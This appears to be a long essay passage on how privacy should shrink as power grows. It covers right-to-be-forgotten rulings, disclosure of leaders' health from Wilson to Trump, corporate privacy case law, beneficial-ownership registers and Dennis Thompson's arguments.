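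The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand erasure of data that is no longer necessary, but exempts data that others need for free expression. In *GC v Google* (2019), the Court of Justice explained how to treat sensitive data under both the regulation and the older law that governed the case. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest 'Right To Be Forgotten' Cases*, the case concerned four unrelated people whose requests Google and the French data protection authority had refused. One of them, GC, wanted Google to remove a link to a video. The European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) describes it as a satirical photomontage about her alleged affair with a mayor whose office she ran, posted while she was running for election. By the time Google refused, she had left that job and was no longer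 a candidate.

The Court held that when a page reveals sensitive facts, such as someone's sex life or political opinions, a search engine may keep the link only if it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. A person's role in public life still counts, but so does the fact that it has ended. One of the four people in the case had been a suspect in an investigation into the funding of a French political party. A judge dropped the case against him fifteen years later, but most of the articles dated from the start of the investigation. For such pages, the Court added a milder remedy than removing the links. Even if the public's interest justifies keeping them, the search engine must rearrange the results so that the first ones show how the case ended.

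In England the High Court applied this approach to two businessmen in *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018), keeping their names secret. A jury had convicted NT1 of conspiracy to account falsely in the late 1990s, and he went to prison for four years. NT2 had pleaded guilty in the early 2000s to a conspiracy involving phone tapping and computer hacking, and got six months. Both convictions were "spent", so English law generally did not require the men to disclose them. The judge, Mark Warby, ordered Google to remove the links about NT2 but not those about NT1. The men differed less in prominence than in whether the old facts still helped people judge their present conduct. NT1 showed no remorse, had misled the public and the court, and was still in business, so the links could warn people who dealt with him. NT2 had accepted his guilt and now worked in a different field, where his old crime was of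 little use in judging him.

*Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) went further because it concerned the newspaper's own archive. In 1994 *Le Soir* reported that a doctor, whom it named, had driven drunk and caused a crash that killed two people. A court convicted him, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, a Belgian order that limits the effects of a conviction. Two years later the paper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the story. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the doctor's name with an X in the online version.

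The European Court of Human Rights accepted the order by twelve votes to five. It said press archives should normally stay intact, and publishers need to review an article only if someone asks. In this case, the driver had never been a public figure, his name added little to a story about road deaths, and the printed paper still contained it. The dissenting judges thought removing the link from search results would have done less damage to the archive. Their objection seems right for articles about former ministers, where the name is usually the point of the story.

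### How exposure ends

A person's exposure can end when officials stop collecting new information, when they destroy the file, when a search engine drops the link, or when a publisher removes the name. Stopping collection protects only the person's future. Destroying the file also protects their past, but it can't be undone if the information matters again. Dropping the link leaves the page in place, so readers can still find it by searching for the event, and the search engine can restore the link later. Removing the name changes the page for every online reader, including historians, though an editor who has kept the original can put the name back.

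American officials stop filing financial disclosures after a final report when they leave office, and the government destroys most reports six years after receiving them, unless investigators still need them. For members of Congress, the six years begin only when the member leaves, so a senator's first report can remain public for decades. A president's first report can reach its destruction date during his second term. The government destroys the reports of losing candidates and rejected nominees after one year, which fits the principle because they never gained the power they sought.

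These retention periods bind only the government. A newspaper or a database such as ProPublica's can keep its copy indefinitely, so the destruction rule protects a prominent official much less than an obscure one whose form nobody downloaded.

### When a minister comes back

People who want former officials' records to stay public argue that the effects of power outlast the office. A motorway contract may run for thirty years, and evidence of a bribe may emerge only when a witness retires. A company can reward a minister years after his decision. Historians need names, because a history of a government without its ministers explains very little. Former ministers can afford lawyers, so a generous right to be forgotten might remove more of their records than of poorer people's.

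The argument for letting public status fade is that scrutiny loses its purpose when a person has no power left to check. People who have been punished for a wrong also need a chance to start again, and lifelong exposure may discourage good candidates from entering politics. But leaving office doesn't always end a person's power, which is why the FATF sets no time limit on banks' checks on former officials.

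Both arguments apply to a hypothetical transport minister who resigned in 2008 for awarding a motorway contract to a firm in which he secretly held shares. A court fined him. Newspapers covered the scandal and revealed that his wife was being treated for depression. He left politics to run a vineyard, and in 2026 he is standing for parliament.

While the former minister was making wine, he had a fair claim to privacy about everything except his time in office. Even then, a European search engine could probably have refused to remove links about the contract, because they concerned his use of public power. A junior clerk who had typed the contract would have had a much better case for removal. If an appeal court had cleared the minister, the first search results for his name should have shown that.

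Now that he is running for office, voters again need to know about the contract, even if the conviction is long spent. He has reattracted the public eye, as the California court put it, and he is asking for the same kind of power that he abused. If a search engine dropped the links during his years at the vineyard, it should restore them. His wife hasn't returned to public life, and voters learn nothing about him from her illness in 2008, so the links to that story should stay hidden.

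His old asset declarations are the harder problem. Under the American rule for ministers, the government would have destroyed them by about 2014 unless they were needed for an investigation. Voters could read his new declaration but couldn't compare it with the last one from his time in office. A comparison might show that he grew rich on payments from the motorway firm. Evidence from India suggests that politicians with something to hide fear such comparisons more than anything else.

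A government could instead seal the declarations after six years and reopen them only if the filer sought office again. This would protect the winemaker's privacy nearly as well as destroying the files, while still letting the public see the candidate's. But whoever holds the sealed files could use them to threaten a rival who is considering a return to office, as the Kremlin can with Russian deputies' hidden wealth. The files would be safer with an independent archive than with a ministry, and the law should open them automatically when a former official registers as a candidate, so that no official can choose whose past to reveal.

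## Health disclosure by heads of state and government

An American president must report a $1,001 share purchase within weeks but can keep a cancer diagnosis private. No law requires presidents to disclose their full health records, according to ABC News' *Trump's physician says the president is in 'excellent health'* (2026), and each administration decides how much to release. A president has about as much medical privacy as a library clerk. Under the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows, he would have less, because a leader whose judgement fails can harm millions of people before anyone stops him.

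Medical facts are more intimate than shareholdings, and people don't choose to fall ill. American and French lawmakers have mostly not required leaders to disclose their medical records, and have instead created procedures for transferring power.

### When a president can't do the job

Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1967, lets a president who expects to be unable to work transfer his powers to the vice president in writing and take them back with a second letter. Joe Biden did this for 85 minutes in November 2021, while he was under anaesthetic for a colonoscopy.

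Section 4 covers a president who can't or won't step aside. Nobody has ever used it. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), an analysis by a Yale Law School clinic, describes the steps:

1. The vice president and at least eight of the 15 heads of executive departments write to the leaders of both houses of Congress, declaring him "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". As soon as they send the letter, the vice president becomes acting president.
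2. The president may reply in writing that he is able to serve.
3. The vice president and department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they don't, the president gets his powers back.
4. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the vice president stays in charge meanwhile. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of the members voting in each house find him unable to serve.

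The president also gets his powers back if Congress does not vote within the 21 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2021). Section 4 is therefore harder to complete than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House before the two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The Constitution doesn't define "unable". The narrowest reading requires a medical diagnosis, while on the broadest the word means whatever the vice president and department heads decide. The Yale clinic prefers a middle reading that lets these officials, after consulting doctors, infer a medical problem from a documented pattern of erratic or incoherent behaviour. A president who merely slows down with age, works shorter hours and appears less often in public probably doesn't qualify as unable.

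Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment gives the people who must judge whether a president is unable to serve no right to see his medical records. The cabinet members among them also owe him their jobs, and the vice president usually owes him a place on the ticket. If the vice president is too ill to act, nobody can start the procedure. Vice President Dick Cheney, who had a long history of heart attacks, prepared for that possibility in 2001 by secretly signing a letter of resignation and leaving it with his lawyer.

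In France, the Constitutional Council decides whether the president is unable to serve. Under Article 7 of the constitution, the government must ask the Council to rule, and a majority of the Council's members must agree. The president of the Senate then takes over but cannot dissolve the National Assembly or call a referendum. If the Council finds the incapacity permanent, the country elects a new president within 20 to 35 days. The president's own ministers do not make the decision, but the Council cannot act until they ask it to, and no French government has ever done so.

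### Wilson, Roosevelt and Kennedy

A stroke in October 1919 left President Woodrow Wilson partly paralysed. His wife and his doctor hid how ill he was and controlled who could see him, and he stayed in office until March 1921. Wilson forced his secretary of state, Robert Lansing, to resign for calling cabinet meetings without him. A department head who backed the use of Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment today would also risk dismissal if Congress sided with the president.

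In March 1944 a navy cardiologist found that Franklin Roosevelt had heart failure and severe high blood pressure. Roosevelt's chief doctor assured the public that he was healthy. Voters re-elected him that November, and he died the following April, before the Second World War ended.

During the 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy's aides denied that he had Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, although he was taking steroids for it. The historian Robert Dallek, who read Kennedy's medical records, found no sign that his illnesses or medicines had impaired his thinking during the Cuban missile crisis. The campaign misled voters about his health, but they would have learned little from the true diagnosis about how he would govern.

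### Mitterrand's secret and *Plon v. France*

François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981 and promised to publish a health bulletin every six months. That November his doctors found that he had cancer. The bulletins continued without mentioning it, and the public did not officially learn of the cancer until 1992. He left office in 1995, at the end of his second seven-year term, and died on 8 January 1996.

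Nine days later the publisher Plon released *Le Grand Secret*, a book by a journalist and Claude Gubler, who had been Mitterrand's private doctor. It described the illness, the treatment and the effort to hide both. Gubler also wrote that Mitterrand had been too sick to serve for part of his second term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Bans Book by Mitterrand's Doctor on Illness*. A Paris judge stopped sales the next day at the family's request, after readers had bought about 40,000 copies. A criminal court gave Gubler a four-month suspended sentence for breaching medical confidentiality. In October 1996 a civil court awarded Mitterrand's widow and three children 340,000 francs and made the ban permanent.

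The publisher complained to the European Court of Human Rights that France had violated its freedom of expression. In *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), the court accepted that the book belonged to a debate of general interest about whether a seriously ill man was fit for the highest office. It assessed the ban at two dates and reached different conclusions. It found the temporary ban of January 1996 lawful because Mitterrand had been dead for only ten days, his family was grieving, and the order would have lapsed if they hadn't brought a full case within a month.

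The judges of the European Court of Human Rights thought the ban was no longer justified by 23 October 1996, when the French civil court made it permanent. Nine and a half months after Mitterrand's death, they gave less weight to his family's grief and more to the public's interest in discussing his presidency. Copies of the book were circulating on the internet, so the ban could no longer keep the information confidential. The family was also getting damages.

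In the cases on old convictions and search results, the passage of time usually strengthened people's privacy claims, but here it helped the publisher because the facts concerned how a president had used his office and he had since died. The Court still stressed that historical debate does not release doctors from their duty of confidence, and it found that the French courts had good reasons to hold the publisher liable for damages. A leader's doctor who tells the truth can therefore still face prosecution, even if nobody can suppress the book for long. The French civil court had said that doctors may not make themselves "guarantors of the proper functioning of State institutions". If the public needs to know about a leader's illness, someone other than the leader's own doctor must be responsible for disclosing it.

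### Biden and the inquiry into his decline

Kevin O'Connor, President Biden's doctor, declared him fit for office in February 2024 without giving him a cognitive test. Biden performed badly in a televised debate that June and abandoned his campaign for re-election in July, aged 81. In May 2025, four months after he left the White House, his office announced that he had prostate cancer that had spread to his bones.

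The Republican-led House Oversight Committee spent much of 2025 investigating whether Joe Biden's White House staff had hidden a mental decline. In *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), it announced "substantial evidence" that they had. The committee also questioned whether Biden had approved everything aides signed for him with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. But according to the Associated Press report in Hutch Post's *Read the report* (2025), the committee produced no concrete evidence that aides had made policy without his knowledge. The House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied that witnesses had consistently described him as engaged and capable.

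O'Connor refused to testify, citing patient confidentiality and his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to RNA News' *House GOP concludes investigation into Biden alleged mental decline*. The committee asked the medical board in Washington to investigate him, partly because he had not given Biden a cognitive exam. Without his testimony, the committee had to judge Biden's health largely from aides' recollections and video footage, and each party reached the conclusion it had expected.

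### What the White House has released about Trump

President Trump's doctor, the navy captain Sean Barbabella, has published far more detail than the law requires. *President Donald J. Trump's Annual Physical Examination Results* (Barbabella, 2025) lists the president's cholesterol, medicines and childhood appendectomy, normal results on depression and anxiety questionnaires, and a score of 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test for dementia. Barbabella noted that Trump had consented to the release.

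Later disclosures often followed public questions. After photographs showed bruises on Trump's hand, Barbabella's *President Donald J. Trump's Health Status Update* (17 July 2025) attributed them to handshaking and aspirin. It also attributed swelling in his legs to chronic venous insufficiency, a common condition in which veins return blood to the heart poorly.

On 10 October 2025 Trump had what Barbabella, in *President Donald J. Trump Completes Comprehensive Follow-Up Evaluation at Walter Reed* (2025), called "advanced imaging", without naming the part of the body. Trump described it as an MRI and said he didn't know what the doctors had scanned. In December the White House said the scan had covered his heart and abdomen and that the results were normal. Although the White House had published his cholesterol levels to the milligram, the public didn't learn that the scan was a CT until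 1 January 2026, nearly twelve weeks later, as Price (2026) reported in *'I want nice, thin blood pouring through my heart'*.

After an examination in May 2026, Barbabella reported that 22 specialists had taken part, that Trump had gained 14 pounds in a year and that he had again scored 30 on the cognitive test. He declared the president "fully fit" to serve. On 11 July Trump said he had "just finished" another physical but didn't give its date. In August Jonathan Reiner, who was Cheney's cardiologist, argued in La Nación's *Fui el cardiólogo de Dick Cheney* (2026) that the president's symptoms and tests needed a fuller public explanation. Reiner relied on published reports and hadn't examined Trump, so his article supports a demand for information but no conclusion about the president's health.

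### Other leaders

Leaders elsewhere also choose what to reveal. Buckingham Palace announced in February 2024 that King Charles III had cancer, without naming the type. In July 2023 an Israeli hospital said that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had suffered from dehydration, and a week later doctors fitted him with a pacemaker. In October 2024 Cameroon's government banned the media from discussing the health of President Paul Biya, then 91. Charles has almost no political power and Biya has ruled since 1982, so in this small group disclosure shrank as power grew, contrary to the principle that more powerful officials should have less privacy.

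American legislators have no duty to disclose their health either. *How much should voters know about lawmakers' health?* (Bullis, 2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos poll in which most Americans said they got too little information about legislators' health. When the article appeared, an undisclosed illness had kept Representative Tom Kean Jr. away from Congress for nearly three months.

### Reports, panels and tests

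Congress could require presidents to publish a yearly medical report, as it requires them to disclose their finances. The president's doctor, an officer who serves under the president, currently writes the report and sends it to the press secretary. If the same doctor wrote it, a mandatory report would come out more regularly but would be no more independent.

An independent panel could solve that problem. Section 4 already allows Congress to create another body to act in place of the department heads. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, has proposed a bipartisan commission of medical experts and retired statespeople, who would choose their own chair. His 2017 version let Congress order the commission to examine the president, and told it to take any refusal into account. The vice president would still have to agree to any transfer of power. Congress would have to create the commission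 by ordinary law, which the president could veto, so the bill has the best chance of passing when it isn't aimed at a particular president.

In 2023, the Republican presidential candidate Nikki Haley proposed mandatory mental competency tests for politicians over 75. Disqualifying presidential candidates who failed would probably require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution sets the qualifications for the office, but a law that only required candidates to publish their scores might not.

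Opponents argue that disclosure would deter leaders from seeing doctors. Trump gave this argument some support when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted his October scan because "it gave them a little ammunition". But the scan attracted attention because it was unexpected and unexplained. If every president had the same tests each year, having one would reveal nothing. The list of tests would need to be short, since experts cited in HealthDay's *White House Says Trump's Imaging Looks Normal, Doctors Question the Testing* (2025) warn that scanning people without symptoms can lead to unnecessary follow-up tests. A fixed schedule also wouldn't remove the deterrent for a leader who needs help between examinations, particularly from a psychiatrist.

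Stigma adds to the risk that disclosure will deter leaders from seeking treatment. Thomas Eagleton had to give up the Democratic vice-presidential nomination in 1972 after the public learned that he had received electric shock treatment for depression. Attitudes may have improved since. Norway's prime minister Kjell Magne Bondevik publicly disclosed that he was taking sick leave for depression in 1998, and he became prime minister again in 2001. But that is only one case, and a leader deciding whether to see a psychiatrist is likely to think of Eagleton.

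Parties would certainly use the information against each other. The House Oversight Committee condemned Biden's aides and, under the same chairman, issued *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Health Transparency*. A medical panel picked by party leaders could become partisan too. Choosing doctors by their professional posts, such as the heads of particular hospital departments, would give politicians less influence over who serves.

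The strongest objection to health disclosure is that medical facts predict performance badly, and it applies to both diagnoses and tests. According to the cover of Gubler's book, a man with Mitterrand's cancer could statistically expect to live between three months and three years, but Mitterrand governed for more than thirteen years. The Montreal test takes about ten minutes and includes drawing a clock and recalling five words. It can pick up signs of dementia, but a perfect score doesn't show that someone can weigh conflicting intelligence reports. A low score should lead to a proper examination, and publishing it first would encourage people to treat it as conclusive.

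### Which medical facts bear on the job?

Most of a leader's medical file fails Warren and Brandeis's test of relevance to public duties. The public does not need to know about Trump's appendectomy at age eleven or his skin cream, though the White House published both. A leader's ability to think clearly, stay awake and communicate does bear on the job, as does any medicine that impairs those abilities. So does an illness likely to end the term early, because voters are also choosing a possible successor.

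Different facts about a leader's health need to reach different people. A deputy must know beforehand when the leader will be under anaesthetic, but the public can learn of it later that day. Voters need to know before an election if a candidate has a disease likely to kill or disable them during the term. Early signs of memory loss should be reported first to independent doctors, who can test whether the loss is real.

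A leader's health could be certified much as an airline captain's is. An American captain over 40 must pass a medical examination every six months. The results go to the regulator, and passengers never see them but can rely on the captain being certified. An independent panel could examine a leader every year and publish only whether he can do the job, any limits on his work, and any serious illness likely to cut the term short. The public would learn less about his body than it does from Barbabella's memos but more about his fitness for office, and the doctors signing the report would not be his subordinates.

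Such a panel would probably have declared Mitterrand able to work in 1981, but it would also have told the French that he had a cancer that might kill him in office. He might have lost authority as a result, despite having years of effective work ahead. If Gubler was right about the second term, the panel would later have had to report that Mitterrand couldn't do his job, and the government could no longer have pretended not to know.

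## Why corporations have less privacy than people

Companies have less privacy than individuals under most laws. The usual reason is that a company exists only because the law lets people set one up, and it has no body, marriage or home life to expose. This artificial-entity argument has little to do with power, since it lowers the privacy of a one-woman dog-grooming company and an oil company equally. American judges have relied on it for more than a century, often mixing it with claims about power.

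### A creature of the state

In 1905 a federal grand jury in New York was investigating whether tobacco companies had broken the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. It ordered Hale, an officer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company, to bring the company's contracts and letters. He refused, partly because they might incriminate him, although prosecutors had offered him immunity.

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Edwin Hale, a corporate officer who had refused to give his company's papers to a grand jury. The Court reasoned that an individual doesn't have to open his business to the state, because his rights are older than the state and he receives only protection from it. But a corporation is "a creature of the State" and receives special privileges through its charter, so the government may inspect its books to see whether it has abused them.

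This reasoning did not fit the facts well, because New Jersey had chartered the company and a federal grand jury wanted the papers. The Court answered that the federal government had the same power over interstate trade as if Congress had created the company. That answer bases federal power on where the company did business rather than on who created it.

The justices also thought that people don't give up all constitutional protection when they form a company. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches still covered MacAndrews & Forbes. They called the order "far too sweeping" because it demanded all the company's agreements and correspondence with six other firms, as well as every letter from more than a dozen. Hale lost anyway because he had refused to produce anything. Justice John Marshall Harlan argued that companies should not have this protection because they are not part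 of "the people" named in the amendment.

### No equality, or no right at all?

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that corporations can claim "no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right ...". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had filed reports showing that they obeyed. About four years later, with no evidence of a new violation, the Commission demanded detailed information about their prices since 1944, and two companies refused. The Court ruled that the Commission could ask even out of "official curiosity", as long as it had the authority, the demand was reasonably clear and the information was relevant.

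In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that corporations cannot claim equality with individuals in the right to privacy. Pollman (2014), in *A Corporate Right to Privacy*, points out that an unequal right is still a right. The same passage of the ruling says that companies should be protected from unlawful demands, and the Court did not recognise an independent constitutional right to privacy until 15 years later. Yet nearly a dozen courts have cited *Morton Salt* to claim that companies have no right to privacy, usually with little explanation. One federal court rejected a catering company's complaint that a city had publicised the company's mouse problem.

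The *Restatement*, which also sets out the rules on private facts, cites *Morton Salt* in the same way. Except when a name or likeness is used, it lets only living individuals sue for invasion of privacy. In *NOC, Inc. v. Schaefer*, a judge relied on this rule to reject a company's suit against a woman who had repeatedly complained about it. The company had already been fined $40,000 under federal law over toxic substances. If it had won, it could have used privacy law against someone whose complaints were of public concern. Anita Allen, a law professor who surveyed such decisions, found that courts kept repeating the rule without giving it much basis in theory or practice.

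### One man and his company

Randy Braswell ran a business in Mississippi, buying and selling equipment, land, timber and oil interests. He owned it directly for 15 years, then turned it into a company in 1980. The next year he set up a second company, of which he was the only shareholder, to own the first. State law required three directors, so his wife and mother served with him, but neither had any say in the business.

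When a grand jury demanded his companies' records, Braswell argued that handing them over would amount to testifying against himself, because it would confirm that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). It agreed that he could have tried the argument if he had never formed a company, but ruled that an officer holds a company's records on its behalf, however small the company is, and so hands them over as its agent.

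In *Braswell*, the Court relied little on the argument that corporations are creatures of the state. It had dropped that argument in 1944, when it applied the same rule to labour unions, which need no state charter. In 1974 it extended the rule to a law partnership of three people. Its remaining reasons were that the records belonged to the organisation and that prosecutors could hardly investigate white-collar crime without them. The first reason is convincing for a union official, who holds papers for thousands of members, but less so for Braswell, who held his company's papers for himself. The majority softened the result by forbidding prosecutors to tell a jury that Braswell himself had delivered the records. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the majority had thereby admitted that the demand did force Braswell to incriminate himself.

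### AT&T's embarrassment

The telephone company AT&T gave the Federal Communications Commission invoices, emails and an assessment of its own staff's conduct during an investigation into possible overcharging. A trade association then requested the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T*. The Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that this exemption covered companies because the Act defines "person" to include a corporation.

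All eight justices who took part in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) rejected the company's claim to "personal privacy." Techdirt's *Supreme Court Says AT&T Has No Right To 'Personal Privacy'* (2011) reports Chief Justice John Roberts's observation that people often use "personal" to mean the opposite of business-related, as when they distinguish personal expenses from business expenses.

This argument differs from the one in *Hale* because it depends on the company having no personal life, and it would apply even if no state had chartered AT&T. It is also narrow. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) argued that the ruling might affect only this one exemption, and AT&T had made no constitutional claim. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Court's FOIA decision cheers openness advocates* notes that companies can use other exemptions to protect trade secrets.

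### What companies may still keep private

European judges have been more willing to speak of a company's privacy. In 1985 French investigators looking into road-building contracts raided 56 companies without a judge's permission and took thousands of documents. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the raids violated Article 8 of the Convention, because the "home" the article protects can include a company's offices. The Court added that governments may have more freedom to intrude on business premises than on a person's house.

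The EU's Court of Justice distinguished more firmly between people and companies in *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010). EU rules required governments to publish online the name of everyone who received farm subsidies, with the amounts. The Court struck down this requirement for individuals because the rules treated someone who got one small payment like someone who got large sums every year. It upheld publication for companies, and said that a company could invoke data protection only if its name identified a person. The farm partnership in the case met this test because it was named after its partners. A farm called Green Valley Ltd would not, even if the same people owned it.

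Courts protect trade secrets mainly to keep competition fair, not to protect privacy, since a recipe or a factory layout reveals nothing about anyone's private life. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that photographers could be liable for taking pictures of an unfinished DuPont plant from an aeroplane, because they might have exposed its secret process to a rival. In 1986 the Supreme Court let environmental inspectors photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant. A company may therefore have a right to keep a fact from its competitors but not from a regulator.

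Pollman proposes asking whether any person needs the company to have a right to privacy. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the answer is nearly always no, because its shareholders are numerous, change often and care mainly about money. Senior executives are a closer case. When Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, was seriously ill, Apple resisted disclosing details of his health, and Pollman found no specific guidance from the stock market regulator on when a company must disclose them. American law requires disclosure of facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. A chief executive's terminal illness could meet that standard, though a president need not disclose one. But the privacy at stake would be Jobs's, and Pollman doubts that Apple needs its own privacy right to protect it.

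A family company or a small association is more likely to need a right to privacy, because its files may reveal its members' religion, finances and political ties. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The NAACP was a corporation, but its claim succeeded because its members feared reprisals if they were identified.

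Judges who rely on the artificial-entity argument can overlook such people. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a privacy claim from a company that ran a social club for gay men in Phoenix, partly because corporations have no private lives. The club's customers did have private lives, but the court held that a business could not sue on their behalf. Pollman's approach is better here because it makes judges look for the people affected before they dismiss the company's claim.

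### Registers of the people behind companies

If a company has little privacy but its owner has a lot, the owner can hide behind it. A minister who wants to conceal a villa can have one company own it and a second company own the first. Governments have responded with registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Banks use these registers to find officials behind corporate accounts, and reporters with access can do the same.

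A 2015 EU law required member states to set up registers of companies' real owners and let people with a legitimate interest see them. In 2018, after the Panama Papers, the EU opened the registers to the public, who could see each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share in the company. In 2021 the newspaper *Le Monde* and its partners copied Luxembourg's register and rearranged it so that reporters could look up a person and find the companies they owned.

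In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice struck down general public access to the EU's registers of companies' beneficial owners. The ruling covered two cases from Luxembourg, one brought by a company called Sovim and the other by an executive identified as WM, who said that publication exposed him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. The Court accepted the aim of preventing money laundering, but held that opening the registers to everyone was not strictly necessary, because anyone could copy the data and build a profile of a person's wealth. The European Commission had argued that limiting access to people with a "legitimate interest" was difficult because the term was hard to define. The Court held that this difficulty did not justify access for everyone, just as it had rejected Lithuania's argument that it lacked staff three months earlier.

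The judges said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest, as do people about to do business with a company. Several countries nevertheless closed their registers to outsiders at first. A 2024 directive listed these groups in law, added academics, and gave member states until 10 July 2026 to provide access. Registers may not reveal to owners which journalists have looked them up. But reporters must now apply for access before they search, which makes it harder to find owners whom nobody yet suspects.

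The United States never opened its register to the public. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their owners and controllers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, for use by law enforcement and, in some cases, banks. Leddy reports in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters expected the data to expose money laundering and other abuses of shell companies, which exist mostly on paper. Congress exempted listed companies, as well as businesses with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US sales and a US office. The duty therefore fell on small firms and shell companies, whereas the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows would suggest the opposite. Congress had a good reason for the exemption, since large employers are easy to find.

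The Treasury dropped the duty of American companies to report their beneficial owners in an interim rule of March 2025, three months after FinCEN's original deadline for most of them. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes the final version, in force since 14 August 2026. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not name American owners. A foreign minister who hides money in a Delaware company therefore stays off the register, though a minister who uses a Cypriot company registered in Texas may appear on it.

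The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for millions of small business owners and announces that FinCEN will delete the information Americans have already reported. The law firm Butler Snow writes in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that this is "not necessarily" the end of reporting for domestic companies. Congress hasn't repealed the Act, so a later administration could try to restore the requirement, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

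### A dog groomer and a grain trader

*Morton Salt* gave two reasons for reducing corporate privacy as if they were one. According to the opinion, corporations have "a collective impact upon society" and derive the privilege of acting as artificial entities from that impact. This is wrong for most companies, millions of which obtain the privilege by filing a form, without having any noticeable effect on society.

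Suppose Ana and Ben both groom dogs, but only Ana does so through a company, which she alone owns. They have the same number of customers and no influence on anybody else. Under *Braswell*, Ana must hand over her company's books even if doing so helps to convict her, while Ben may be able to refuse. Since influence can't explain the difference, the best explanation is a bargain. Ana gives up some privacy, and in return the company's creditors usually can't take her house if it goes bankrupt. This is a fair reason to make her register her name and keep proper accounts, which tell creditors whom they are dealing with, but a poor reason to make her reveal anything else.

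Cargill, a private company that trades grain and other farm products, had more than 140,000 employees and revenue above $130 billion in 2013, according to Pollman. Federal securities law doesn't require it to publish regular reports, because the law exists to protect investors and private companies have few. A far smaller company with listed shares must publish its accounts and its executives' pay. If disclosure were required because of a company's influence on the public, Cargill would have to publish at least as much.

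Influence doesn't depend on a charter either. J. P. Morgan's bank was a partnership when he bought control of his insurance company. The Supreme Court didn't apply the corporate rule to partnerships like the one in its 1974 case until decades after his death. In his lifetime, an incorporated corner shop therefore had a weaker constitutional claim to keep its books private than the most powerful bank in the country.

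The argument that companies owe disclosure because the state creates them supports the same basic duties for every company, mainly to the state and to people who deal with the company. It gives no reason for a bigger company to disclose more. Only the argument that disclosure is owed because of influence supports the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows. That argument would apply equally to a partnership, a billionaire acting in his own name or, if it holds for them, AI systems that no state has chartered. In Hale v. Henkel, the Supreme Court relied on the state's role in creating the company, and courts have rarely needed the argument from influence.

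British law uses both legal form and size to decide what a business must publish. Every limited company must file accounts that anyone can read online, but a small one may file much less than a large one, even if neither has listed shares. If Cargill were British, it would have to publish full audited accounts, while Ana would have to publish only a short set. Ben would not have to publish any accounts, and neither would a sole trader with Cargill's revenue.

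## What could justify less privacy for more power

The influence of Cargill or a government minister is a reason to require more disclosure from them than from a dog groomer only if people subject to influence have a claim to information about whoever holds it. Defenders of the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows give five moral grounds for that claim: powerful people must answer to those who gave them power, can do more harm by misusing it, chose their position, can watch everyone else, and can defend themselves better. Judges have used some of these grounds in defamation law. As moral arguments, they justify disclosing different facts, and some give no reason to expose a prime minister more than a town councillor.

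### Answering to those who gave the power

Officials exercise power that belongs to citizens. Anyone who exercises power for others owes them an account of how he used it, and citizens can't judge an official's account without knowing what might have swayed him. If these premises hold, an official has no right to hide such influences. The artificial-entity argument about companies similarly relies on the premise that whoever grants a power may attach conditions to it.

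The Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the main statement of the view that officials' privacy should shrink as their power grows. He made an early version of the case in *The Private Lives of Public Officials* (1981) and returned to it in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987). According to *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, Dobel's (1988) review of the 1987 book, Thompson held that the higher the office, the more of an official's private life others may examine, provided the conduct has a causal or symbolic connection with the job. One example was Griffin Bell, an attorney general who belonged to a club that discriminated. Officials who make their private life part of their public image also open it to scrutiny. Thompson applied these principles to elected, appointed and career officials alike, but thought that career officials should usually be scrutinised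 by their superiors rather than the public.

Thompson (1991) argued in *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, a speech to government ethics officers, that citizens can't judge officials by their decisions alone. Officials act under many pressures at once, and a distant citizen can't tell which of them led to a decision. She can see only the circumstances, such as a gift from an interested company, and knows from experience what such circumstances tend to lead to. When a Senate committee examined whether five senators had done improper favours for the banker Charles Keating, Senator Alan Cranston objected that only he could judge his own conduct: "You were not there. I was there." Thompson thought this attitude had no place in a democracy.

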